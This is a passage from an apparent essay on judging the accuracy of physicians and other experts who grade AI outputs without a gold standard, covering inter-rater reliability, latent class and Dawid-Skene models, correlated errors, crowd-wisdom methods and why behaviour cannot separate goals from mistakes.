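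The finding that reviewers disagree has held up much better. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate each of the 480 deaths that occurred at an Ottawa hospital over three months, on a scale from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.14, so only about a seventh of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the deaths. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for a single review of whether a death was preventable. They calculate that at a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of one death before it could confidently punish anyone or change its procedures.

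The standard formula for averaging gives the same range. If one review has reliability κ, the average of n reviews has reliability

nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

When κ is 0.35, the average of eight reviews has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of seventeen has a reliability of 0.90. When κ is 0.14, as in Ottawa, it takes 25 reviews to reach 0.80. But averaging only removes differences between reviewers. If hindsight makes all 25 reviewers too harsh, the average will also be too harsh.

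Unreliable reviewers also tend to overcount rare errors, as Kobewka and colleagues point out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer recognises 15 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. She will report 64 preventable deaths, more than three times the true number, and 49 of those verdicts will be mistaken. An auditor who checks the grades given by a developer's physicians can also misjudge what counts as an error, so if the physicians rarely make errors, she could easily make more mistakes than she finds.

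Experts can also disagree about whether a difference between two readings matters. Price, Grunfeld and colleagues (2010), in *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, studied 93 patients in Nova Scotia whose pathology had been read at one hospital and reread at another. In 80 cases the two reports differed in ways that might affect treatment. Two medical oncologists rated how much each difference mattered and agreed on 58 of the 80, with a weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with partial credit for close ratings) of 0.36. Two radiation oncologists agreed on 67, but their kappa was only 0.20 because they rated most of the differences as unimportant, which made agreement by chance more likely.

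Some of this was a difference of emphasis. One medical oncologist commented more on further surgery, and the other mostly on drug treatment. Price and colleagues also warn against assuming that the second pathologist was right, because follow-up studies have sometimes shown that the first was right, or that neither was. Even the course of the disease is an imperfect check, since treatment changes it.

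### Skin lesions that defeat AI and dermatologists

A mistake that experts share won't show up as disagreement, and an AI system may share it too. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. All five got the same 823 images wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all five would have shared about three at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had got right. Their diagnoses matched the label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. They also agreed with one another less on the difficult images, with a kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.456 on the others.

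The photographs may lack the information needed for a diagnosis, or the dermatologists and the networks may be misreading information that they contain. The labels could also be wrong, because searching for images that every network gets "wrong" tends to turn up mislabelled ones. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of 254 of the difficult images to their source, and 245 of those labels came from laboratory examination of the tissue. This makes mislabelling less likely, but pathologists are themselves inconsistent about moles and early melanomas, as the repeat studies of skin biopsies showed.

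Poor image quality explains only a little of the difficulty. It caused the dermatologists trouble with 18 of the 270 images, so even if all 18 were in the difficult group, they made up less than a tenth of it. The dermatologists' wrong answers mostly differed from one another, which suggests that many of the photographs don't contain enough information to decide. If the same misleading feature had fooled them all, they should have agreed on the wrong answer. But in 13 of 26 difficult images of ordinary moles, the majority diagnosed melanoma, which could be a shared mistake or a sensible preference for a false alarm over a missed cancer.

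The study by Cino and colleagues leaves open which explanation is right. One way to find out would be for the same dermatologists to examine the patients in person. If they then got the diagnosis right, the photographs were probably inadequate. Other specialists could also try to diagnose the lesions from the original photographs. If they succeeded, the photographs contained enough information and the first group misread them. Until someone does this, a developer shouldn't take agreement between an AI system and an expert as proof that both are right.

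### AI oversight experiments with known answers

Oversight researchers can avoid many of these problems by using questions whose answers they already know. Much of this work concerns scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues seemed encouraging because people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone.

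Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who ended up with the wrong one (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6). Accuracy was highest when they had sent none. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

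That strategy can outscore both the person alone and the model alone, even if nobody catches a subtle mistake. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions overall, and a person knows the answer to 30% of them. If the model is right on 65% of the rest, a person who defers to it on those will score 75.5%. But the advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question that she can, which is when oversight would matter most. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the study's other test, on long stories that participants had no time to read, so deferring can't explain the gains there.

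In their own main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into or out of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second probability. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a third. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

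Participants who had the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. What they learned online made them more confident in GPT-4 even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Specialists reviewed the research questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

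Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of that confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks GPT-4's answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that a search will turn up nothing against it 95% of the time if the answer is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Finding nothing should raise her confidence to 78%, even if the answer is wrong. To separate bias from lack of expertise, the experiment would have needed a group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might also do better.

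### Which tasks have answers

All this was measurable because the researchers knew in advance which 12 of GPT-4's 48 answers were wrong. Some other oversight tasks also have answers that can be checked. Software can check a formal proof, tests can expose many faults in a program, and a forecast eventually comes true or doesn't. For longer pieces of reasoning, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Researchers can use these notes to tell whether an overseer who rejects a flawed solution has found the real flaw or was right by luck.

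In surgery or law, though, the "known" answer is usually one that specialists have verified, so it is a reference standard rather than a gold standard. Such tests also have a selection problem much like the one with autopsies. Their writers look for questions with clear answers, so an overseer's error rate on them may poorly predict how she handles contested questions.

Outcomes can only partly settle whether advice was good. With records from thousands of users, a developer could estimate how many heart attacks a cautious chatbot would catch that a relaxed one would miss, and how many needless hospital visits it would cause. Those estimates would correct a physician who had the risks wrong, but they would not settle how many needless visits are worth accepting to catch one more heart attack.

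Research judgement is harder still to check. If two scientists disagree about which of two projects an AI system should pursue, usually only one project goes ahead, and nobody learns how the other would have turned out. The result may take years. Well-chosen projects also sometimes fail, so the scientist whose project failed may still have given the better advice.

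## Estimating accuracy when no correct answers are available

No autopsy or later event will show who was right about most of the grades that AI developers collect. If several people have judged the same cases, though, their grades still provide some information about accuracy. Raters who are usually right will usually agree with one another, and a rater who is often wrong will tend to disagree with all of them. The physician who trusts the antacid test will therefore stand out if her colleagues know better.

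### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose that several physicians mark chatbot replies as adequate or inadequate, and that each physician has a fixed chance p of being right, whichever answer is correct. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula is simpler on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. If q = 2p − 1, then

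2 × agreement − 1 = q₁ × q₂

The agreement rate between two raters isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. If two physicians agree on 82% of replies, each could be right 90% of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 82% of the time. Adding a third physician removes the ambiguity, because the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies.

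In an invented example, physicians A and B agree on 82% of replies, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 74%. The product of A's and B's q is therefore 0.64, and the other two products are 0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's q squared, which is 0.64. A's q is then 0.8, B's is also 0.8, and C's is 0.6. Converted back to accuracy, these values mean that A and B are right 90% of the time and C is right 80% of the time.

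The calculation assumes that each case has one correct answer, which all the raters are trying to give. Raters who apply different standards break this assumption even if none of them is mistaken. The calculation also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same correct answer, one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's. If A wrongly passes a reply, B must be no more likely to pass it than any other reply that should fail. Finally, the raters must be better than chance, because physicians who were right 10%, 10% and 20% of the time would produce the same agreement rates as physicians who were right 90%, 90% and 80% of the time.

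Small samples can be misleading. If A and C had agreed on 70 replies out of 100 instead of 74, the same calculation would put A at 87%, B at 94% and C at 77%. A difference of four replies could easily arise by chance, yet it makes A and B look quite different when they are equally accurate.

Real raters are also seldom equally accurate on both answers. *Consensus theory*, which pools raters' answers and gives more weight to the more competent raters, likewise assumes that they are. According to *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, the method's estimates seemed to hold up in 1,200 simulated data sets even when raters were biased towards one answer. But the three-rater formula can fail badly when one answer is much more common. If three graders tick "adequate" 95% of the time without reading anything, each pair will agree on 90.5% of replies, and the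 formula will estimate each grader's accuracy at 95%.

### Three readers and 1,692 chest X-rays

A latent class model treats the correct answers as unobserved and infers them, along with the raters' accuracy, from patterns of agreement. It can give each rater two error rates, one for cases where the correct answer is yes and one for cases where it is no. With three raters there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater, plus the prevalence, which is the share of cases where the correct answer is yes. Three yes/no ratings can form eight patterns, and because their frequencies add up to 100%, seven of them are free to vary, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. With two raters there are five unknowns but only three free frequencies, which is why *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers.

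Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, give an example with three experienced readers who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The readers were looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. All three marked 34 men as having it and 1,513 as not having it, and they split on the other 145. The model estimates that 5.4% of the men had thickening and gives the readers these error rates:

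| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked thickening that was absent | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed thickening that was present | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

If the researchers had taken the majority's verdict as correct, the readers would have appeared to miss only 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. Those rates are too low because a man whose thickening two readers missed would no longer count as having it. The model can also give some weight to a lone dissenter. By its estimates, a man whom only reader 1 marked has about a 27% chance of having thickening, compared with about 6% for a man whom only reader 2 marked.

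These numbers are much less certain than they look. With only about 90 affected men, the 95% confidence interval for reader 2's miss rate runs from about 2% to 69%. Walter and Irwig offer several explanations for reader 2's poor results: he may be less accurate, he may be using a different diagnostic strategy despite attempts to standardise the readers' definitions, or readers 1 and 3 may be making the same mistakes. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the model estimates seven unknowns from only seven free frequencies, which leaves no data to test it.

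### Dawid and Skene's method

Many clinical ratings have more than two possible answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's errors in such ratings by starting from a rough guess and improving it. People who label data for AI still use this model.

1. Guess the answers. If four out of five raters put a patient in category 2, start with an 80% chance that category 2 is correct.
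2. Estimate each rater's confusion table, which records how often she gives each rating when each category is correct. A patient with an 80% chance of being in category 2 counts as 0.8 of a category 2 patient. Estimate how common each category is in the same way.
3. Recalculate the chances for each patient, giving more weight to raters whose tables show few errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

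In the third step, the chance that category k is correct is proportional to

(how common k is) × (the chance that rater 1 would give her rating if k were correct) × (the same chance for rater 2) × …

Weighting raters by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two answers are equally common, two raters are each right 70% of the time, and a third, who is right 95% of the time, disagrees with them. Her answer alone gives odds of 19 to 1 in her favour. The other two raters' answers divide those odds by about 5.4, leaving about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance that she is right.

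Dawid and Skene tried the method on ratings from five anaesthetists, who used a four-point scale to rate 45 patients' fitness for surgery from a standard form. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic reanalysed the same data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023). For 40 of the 45 patients, their model gave one category a probability close to 1. For another patient, it gave category 2 a 60% probability and category 1 a 40% probability. Most of the estimated errors were only one point on the scale.

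Relying on that near-certainty would be unwise because the model has 63 unknowns for 45 patients, counting the prevalences and 12 independent error rates for each anaesthetist. The original procedure also produces overconfident estimates, including probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Pullin and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version, which starts from a mild assumption that raters are fairly accurate and reports a range of plausible values.

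One of the anaesthetists rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the model treats those ratings as independent given the correct category. If she made the same mistake each time, the model would count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

Pullin and colleagues also analysed dentists' readings of tooth X-rays. Four of the five dentists were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. The fifth dentist may be worse at recognising a healthy tooth or may be readier to call a doubtful shadow decay, and the confusion table would look much the same in either case.

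### Two tests in two populations

Two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if they judge two groups of cases. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. There are six unknowns: the false positive and false negative rates of each test, and the prevalence in each group. Two tests can produce four patterns of results, which gives three free frequencies per group and six in all, as many as there are unknowns.

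This method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations, the prevalences differ, and the tests are conditionally independent. If the prevalences were equal, the second population would add no new information. As in the three-rater example, a mirror-image solution fits equally well, so the researchers must also assume that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. Using the model, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%.

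Hui and Walter were unusual in being able to check their estimates. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates agree impressively well with these rates, given how similar the tests are. Hui and Walter suggest that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine tests both rely on a skin reaction. However, the check covers only missed cases, and the 362 patients come from the same sanatorium study that supplied one of the populations. Both tests also miss so few cases that shared misses could not distort the estimates much.

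A developer could apply the same method to two physicians by having them judge replies from a weak chatbot and a strong one. The prevalence of inadequate replies would certainly differ between the two sets of replies. But the strong chatbot's inadequate replies might be harder to spot, in which case the physicians would miss more of them. Their error rates would then differ between the two sets, and the estimates would be wrong.

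### When raters share a blind spot

All these methods assume conditional independence, an assumption that often fails. Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. Mistakes can also cluster when raters share no belief. If some cases are easy and others are borderline, as with breast biopsies, most of the mistakes will fall on the borderline ones.

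The three-rater formula shows how much harm this can do. Suppose that A and B both believe in the antacid test. They give the same wrong answer on 15% of replies, and each makes a separate mistake on another 5%, so each is right 80% of the time. C knows better and is right 95% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with theirs. A and B agree on 90% of replies, and C agrees with each of them on 77%. The formula then gives these estimates:

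| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% |
| B | 80% | 95% |
| C | 95% | 80% |

The estimates nearly reverse the true accuracies. A and B agree more often than the formula predicts for two people who are each right only 80% of the time, so it overestimates their accuracy. Where A and B make the same mistake, C's correct answers then count as errors. When C disagrees with both colleagues, she is right 79% of the time, but a model using these estimates would assign a 99% probability to her being wrong.

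This case matters most for oversight because a developer might respond by retraining C or dropping her from the panel. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) states that the three-test formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

Adding a fourth rater lets researchers test whether the model fits, because four raters produce 15 free frequencies for 9 unknowns, but this helps less than one might hope. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) examines how well such checks work. It simulates four medical tests, the first two of which tend to miss the same patients, using 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of conditions, and then fits a model that wrongly assumes independence.

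The checks detected a problem in about 65–74% of the data sets. But they identified the first two tests as the source only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly identified the third and fourth tests 50–65% of the time. This happened because the model treated agreement between the first two tests as a sign of disease, so it counted many sick patients as healthy when both tests missed them. The third and fourth tests correctly detected disease in some of those patients, which made them appear to share false alarms. The model also overestimated the share of sick patients that the first two tests detected, typically by about 9 percentage points and in extreme cases by nearly 40.

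### Equally good fits with different answers

Researchers can model shared mistakes, but they have to specify the form the sharing takes. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that choosing the wrong form can bias the estimates of accuracy and prevalence. With only a few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which form is right.

An example with three equally good raters shows why. Suppose that each pair agrees on 82% of cases and that yes and no are equally common. One explanation is that each rater is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently. Another is that all three give the same wrong answer on 10% of cases, and that on the rest each is independently right 89% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy would then be only 80%. Both explanations predict that all three raters will agree on 73% of cases, and they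 predict the same frequency for every other pattern of answers, so collecting more cases from the same raters would not show which explanation is correct.

Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* explains that two of the main rival models in medicine are the Gaussian random effects model and the finite mixture model. In the first, cases vary smoothly in how hard they are for every rater. The second divides cases into groups, such as clear ones that everyone gets right and doubtful ones that people can get wrong. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that these models are usually very hard to distinguish with ten or fewer tests. It adds that ten tests would be unrealistic in most studies, and asking ten specialists to grade every chatbot reply is surely unrealistic too.

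### What medical researchers do about it

One response is to use a model that relaxes the assumption of conditional independence, which Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) say is rarely, if ever, thought to hold in clinical practice. Their paper, *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compares two such models. The popular latent trait model assumes each patient has one hidden quantity that affects all their test results. The multivariate probit model allows each pair of tests to have its own correlation, with separate correlations for sick and healthy patients.

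On simulated data, the multivariate probit model did better overall. The latent trait model did acceptably on data generated from it, but it failed when the correlations varied a lot between pairs, and sometimes did worse than assuming independence. So a rough correction for shared mistakes isn't necessarily safer than none. Cerullo and colleagues also found that getting the correlations right mattered less when the tests detected nearly all cases, which fits the good result for the tuberculosis tests.

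Flexible models have more unknowns than the data can determine, so researchers usually add Bayesian priors, which state in advance what values are plausible. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* uses this approach to compare four algorithms that search hospital records for pneumonia. The researchers first assumed that the algorithms' errors were independent. They then allowed the algorithm that reads diagnostic codes to share errors with two others, one that uses the recorded reason for treatment and one that uses radiology. This is sensible because it draws on knowledge of how the algorithms work. But when two explanations fit equally well, as in the example with the traps, the prior determines whether the estimated accuracy is 90% or 80%. Readers therefore need to see the prior, and medicine has had reporting guidelines for Bayesian studies of this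 kind since 2017.

The best remedy is to find the correct answers for some of the cases. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises follow-up work by Albert and Dodd, who found that if even a small percentage of cases have gold-standard results, the estimates depend little on the assumed form of the shared mistakes. In the example with the shared antacid belief, checking a random sample of 100 replies would probably show that C is much better than A and B.

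The sample should include replies on which everyone agreed, because if only disagreements are checked, a mistake that every rater makes will never reach the final check. Medical researchers have a version of checking only disagreements, called discrepancy analysis, in which a further test resolves the conflicting results. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers generally advise against it because it gives biased estimates. An expert panel is a weak substitute for a gold standard in finding mistakes that every rater makes, since its members may make the same ones.

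### Similarity to other people's decisions

A simpler method, which works without a model, ranks raters by how often they agree with everyone else. Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested it on yes/no decisions in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. They knew the correct answers in each area, so they could check the ranking. People who agreed with others more often tended to be more accurate.

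Under the three-rater formula, a rater's agreement with her colleagues rises with her own accuracy, provided that mistakes are independent and the colleagues are better than chance on average. In the first example, A and B each average 78% agreement with the other two and C averages 74%, so agreement ranks them correctly. With the shared antacid belief, A and B average 83.5% and C only 77%, although C is the most accurate of the three. Low agreement is useful for finding careless raters, but on its own it's a poor reason to dismiss an expert.

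Results from dentistry are more mixed. *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion* looked for groups among 61 people who diagnosed erosive tooth wear. The largest group had 15 members, divided equally among students, specialists and non-specialists. They averaged 0.90 on a measure that combines performance on worn and healthy teeth, compared with 0.76 for all 61 people. But three smaller groups whose members also judged alike scored only 0.81, 0.82 and 0.74, so agreement among a few raters is not enough to show that they are accurate.

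### Asking raters to predict one another

None of the methods so far can reliably identify the correct answer when only a minority of raters give it and the majority share a misconception. Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, found a method that sometimes can. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts how other raters will answer.

Suppose that ten physicians say whether relief from an antacid rules out a heart problem. Six wrongly say yes, and because the belief seems obvious to them, they predict that 90% of physicians will agree. The other four correctly say no, but they know that the misconception is common and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is that 82% will say yes and 18% will say no. Since 40% actually say no, more than twice the predicted share, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and the method selects it even though most of the physicians said yes.

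Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested this rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, using questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. The rule works when the people who are right know more about the mistaken majority than the majority knows about them. It may fail if all ten physicians trust the antacid test, or if the four who distrust it assume that everybody else is as well informed as they are.

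The "surprisingly popular" method can also select an answer when there is no correct one. For example, most physicians might want every user with chest pain sent to hospital and assume that nearly all their colleagues agree. The answer favored by a minority who accept slightly more risk could then be surprisingly popular merely because the majority underestimated the size of that minority.

Prelec's earlier method, from *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), is meant instead to reward people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers. A rater earns points for accurately predicting how others will answer, and more points if her own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Prelec argues that a rational person should treat her own opinion as evidence about what others think. She should therefore expect her true opinion to be more common than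 the others predict, which makes honesty her best strategy if everyone else is honest too.

Peer prediction, which uses a related idea, rewards each rater according to how well her report helps predict another rater's. This could discourage a bored grader from ticking boxes at random, but a physician who sincerely believes in the antacid test would still be rewarded for saying so. In some versions, raters can also do well by all agreeing to give the same answer. Most specialists who give feedback are presumably trying to be honest, so sincere mistakes are the bigger worry.

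### AI labels and AI judges

AI researchers have adapted these models because the people who label their data vary in skill. GLAD, an extension of Dawid and Skene's model, also estimates how difficult each item is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that separates an item's difficulty from a labeller's lasting tendencies and from occasion noise. The paper found evidence of all three in a data set in which several people had judged how one sentence relates to another.

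Estimating a single best answer still discards information about how much the raters disagreed. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that when developers adjust an AI system's confidence to match majority-vote labels, the system can look well calibrated but be overconfident about cases where raters disagree. Using the full spread of labels cut the calibration error by 55–87% compared with a standard method, though the medical part of their evidence used simulated annotators.

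Developers also use AI systems as judges, and can cheaply have several grade every answer. Conditional independence is especially doubtful here, because the judges may have learned from much of the same data. The neural networks in the skin-lesion study by Cino and colleagues shared far more mistakes than they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose a developer fits a latent class model to the grades of five similar AI judges and one physician. When the judges share a mistake, the physician is in the same position as C, and the model will probably rank her as the least accurate of the six.

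## What patterns of agreement cannot decide

In the earlier example of three physicians, A and B agreed on 82% of replies, and C agreed with each of them on 74%. If every reply has one correct mark, these figures imply that A and B are right 90% of the time and C 80%. But the figures fit equally well if A and B share a standard for adequate advice and each misapplies it on 10% of replies, while C makes no mistakes but applies a different standard that is also defensible. C's standard is stricter about some symptoms and more relaxed about others, and on 20% of replies it gives the opposite mark to the standard A and B share.

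A and C agree when A applies her own standard correctly and the two standards give the same mark, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of replies. They also agree when A slips on a reply where the standards differ, because her slip then matches C's mark. If A slips as often on those replies as on others, this adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, for a total of 74%. The same calculation gives 74% for B and C. If C's standard also reverses the same share of adequate and inadequate replies, each of the eight patterns of marks is as common in one story as in the other. A latent class model then can't distinguish the two stories, however many replies the physicians grade.

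A and B outvote C on 17% of replies. C is wrong on about 95% of those replies in the original story, whereas in the new story nobody has made a mistake on about 95% of them.

The developer should retrain C in the original story and keep her marks in the new one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the records can handle both situations well. The paper is about learning a person's preferences, but the proof is general. Because the marks look the same, any rule has the same chance of choosing "retrain" in both stories, so no rule can be right more than 50% of the time in both. For example, a rule that chooses "retrain" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time in the original story and 30% in the new one.

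Asking C to grade old replies again would help a little:

| Why C gives different marks | Agreement with A or B | Agreement with her own earlier marks |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 74% | 68% |
| A lasting misconception | 74% | 100% |
| A different defensible standard | 74% | 100% |

The last two rows are identical because regrading can detect only slips. A fourth physician who always agrees with C wouldn't settle the matter either, since the two may have learned the same standard or the same mistake.

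### Separating goals from mistakes

The difficulty isn't specific to grading. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation can't reveal what she wants and where she goes wrong. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores actions by how well they serve her goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all her skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the result:

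behaviour = p(R)

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has very strong cards, and Bob, who has been playing confidently, can beat her only if he holds one particular pair. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the better cards win the money. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold the pair. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds it. The two goals are opposites but lead to the same call. If Bob turns out to have nothing, Alice gets what she wanted in the first case but has blundered in the second.

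More generally, for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour when pursuing that goal. For example, C's behaviour is consistent with wanting to harm patients, provided she is very bad at it.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself:

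- C wants nothing, and just gives the marks she gives.
- C wants to give exactly those marks, and always succeeds.
- C wants to avoid giving those marks, and always fails.

A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to cover her biases in detail. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

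This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. If C's marks do come from her goals and biases, describing those might be the shortest way to describe the marks. But even if the true explanation were the shortest, reversing both the goals and the planner would produce identical behaviour and take only a few more symbols. A physician who competently pursues good care would be only slightly simpler to describe than one who wants bad care and always does the opposite of what she intends.

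Reward models have a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for overseers who don't pay full attention, or who lean towards one answer by default, perhaps because it is longer:

log-odds of preferring A = attention × (r(A) − r(B)) + default

If two-thirds of physicians prefer A to B, the log-odds of preferring A are 0.69. With no default, a reward gap of 0.69 fits if attention is 1, and a gap of 1.39 fits if attention is 0.5. A gap of −0.5, which would mean that B is better, also fits if attention is 1 and the default towards A is 1.19. The paper proves that some set of defaults will make any rewards fit the comparisons, so a larger reward model or more comparisons can't determine which rewards are correct.

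### Assumptions and experiments that help

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't establish them. Some are easy to accept in medicine, where nobody seriously believes that C is trying to harm patients and failing.

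One modest assumption is that we know what a person is trying to do on some tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes estimating her biases on those tasks and using the estimates to infer her goals on others. A developer could include some replies that everyone agrees how to mark among those C sees. If C marked 99% of these correctly, carelessness probably wouldn't explain why her marks differ elsewhere. But these replies wouldn't show that she trusts the antacid test unless some of them involved antacids.

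Stronger assumptions about how people choose let us infer more about their preferences, but are less realistic. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if we assume only that someone gradually learns to act well, we can identify her favourite option in each situation but can't learn anything general about how she ranks the others. We can estimate the rest of her ranking if we assume that her chance of choosing an option rises with its value according to a fixed formula. The paper acknowledges that this formula doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

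Researchers can also change the situation instead of only observing it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows mathematically that a series of trials in which choices earn no reward can separate a person's preferences from her confirmation bias. A developer could do something similar by rewriting the criterion, for example from "gives adequate advice to seek emergency care" to "tells the user to go to an emergency department now". If C then marks the criterion as not met for the chest-pain reply, she probably understood the reply all along and disagreed about what is adequate.

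She might still think the conditional advice adequate because she trusts the antacid test, so somebody has to ask for her reasons. If she said, "The antacid worked, so it can't be the heart," that would show that she had made an error. Stated reasons are the best evidence available, and some researchers fit models to labels that come with explanations and repeat judgements. But people don't always know why they made a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of questions changed how people described their own values.

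### Disagreement over photographs of skin conditions

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, try to separate two causes of disagreement among dermatologists. Annotation uncertainty comes from flaws in the labelling process, such as mistakes, inexperience and poor tools. Inherent uncertainty arises when a photograph doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. Hiring more dermatologists or training them better can reduce annotation uncertainty but generally can't reduce inherent uncertainty.

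The dermatologists ranked the conditions each patient might have, choosing from 419. Developers usually combine such rankings into one answer that they treat as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead generate many sets of probabilities for the conditions that could plausibly explain the rankings. Annotation uncertainty is high if the most probable condition often changes from one set to another, and inherent uncertainty is high if the probabilities within each set are spread over several conditions.

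In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between melanoma and haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One AI system's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma. They contained the leading condition in 70% of the sets under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second system suggested both conditions, and its suggestions contained the leading one in 100% and 99% of the sets.

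How much the sets vary depends on a reliability setting, which represents how far the analyst trusts the dermatologists. Suppose their rankings favour one condition over another by two to one. In the simpler of the two statistical models, the same rankings give a 75% chance that the favoured condition is really ahead at a setting of 3, 97% at a setting of 30, and 100% with complete trust.

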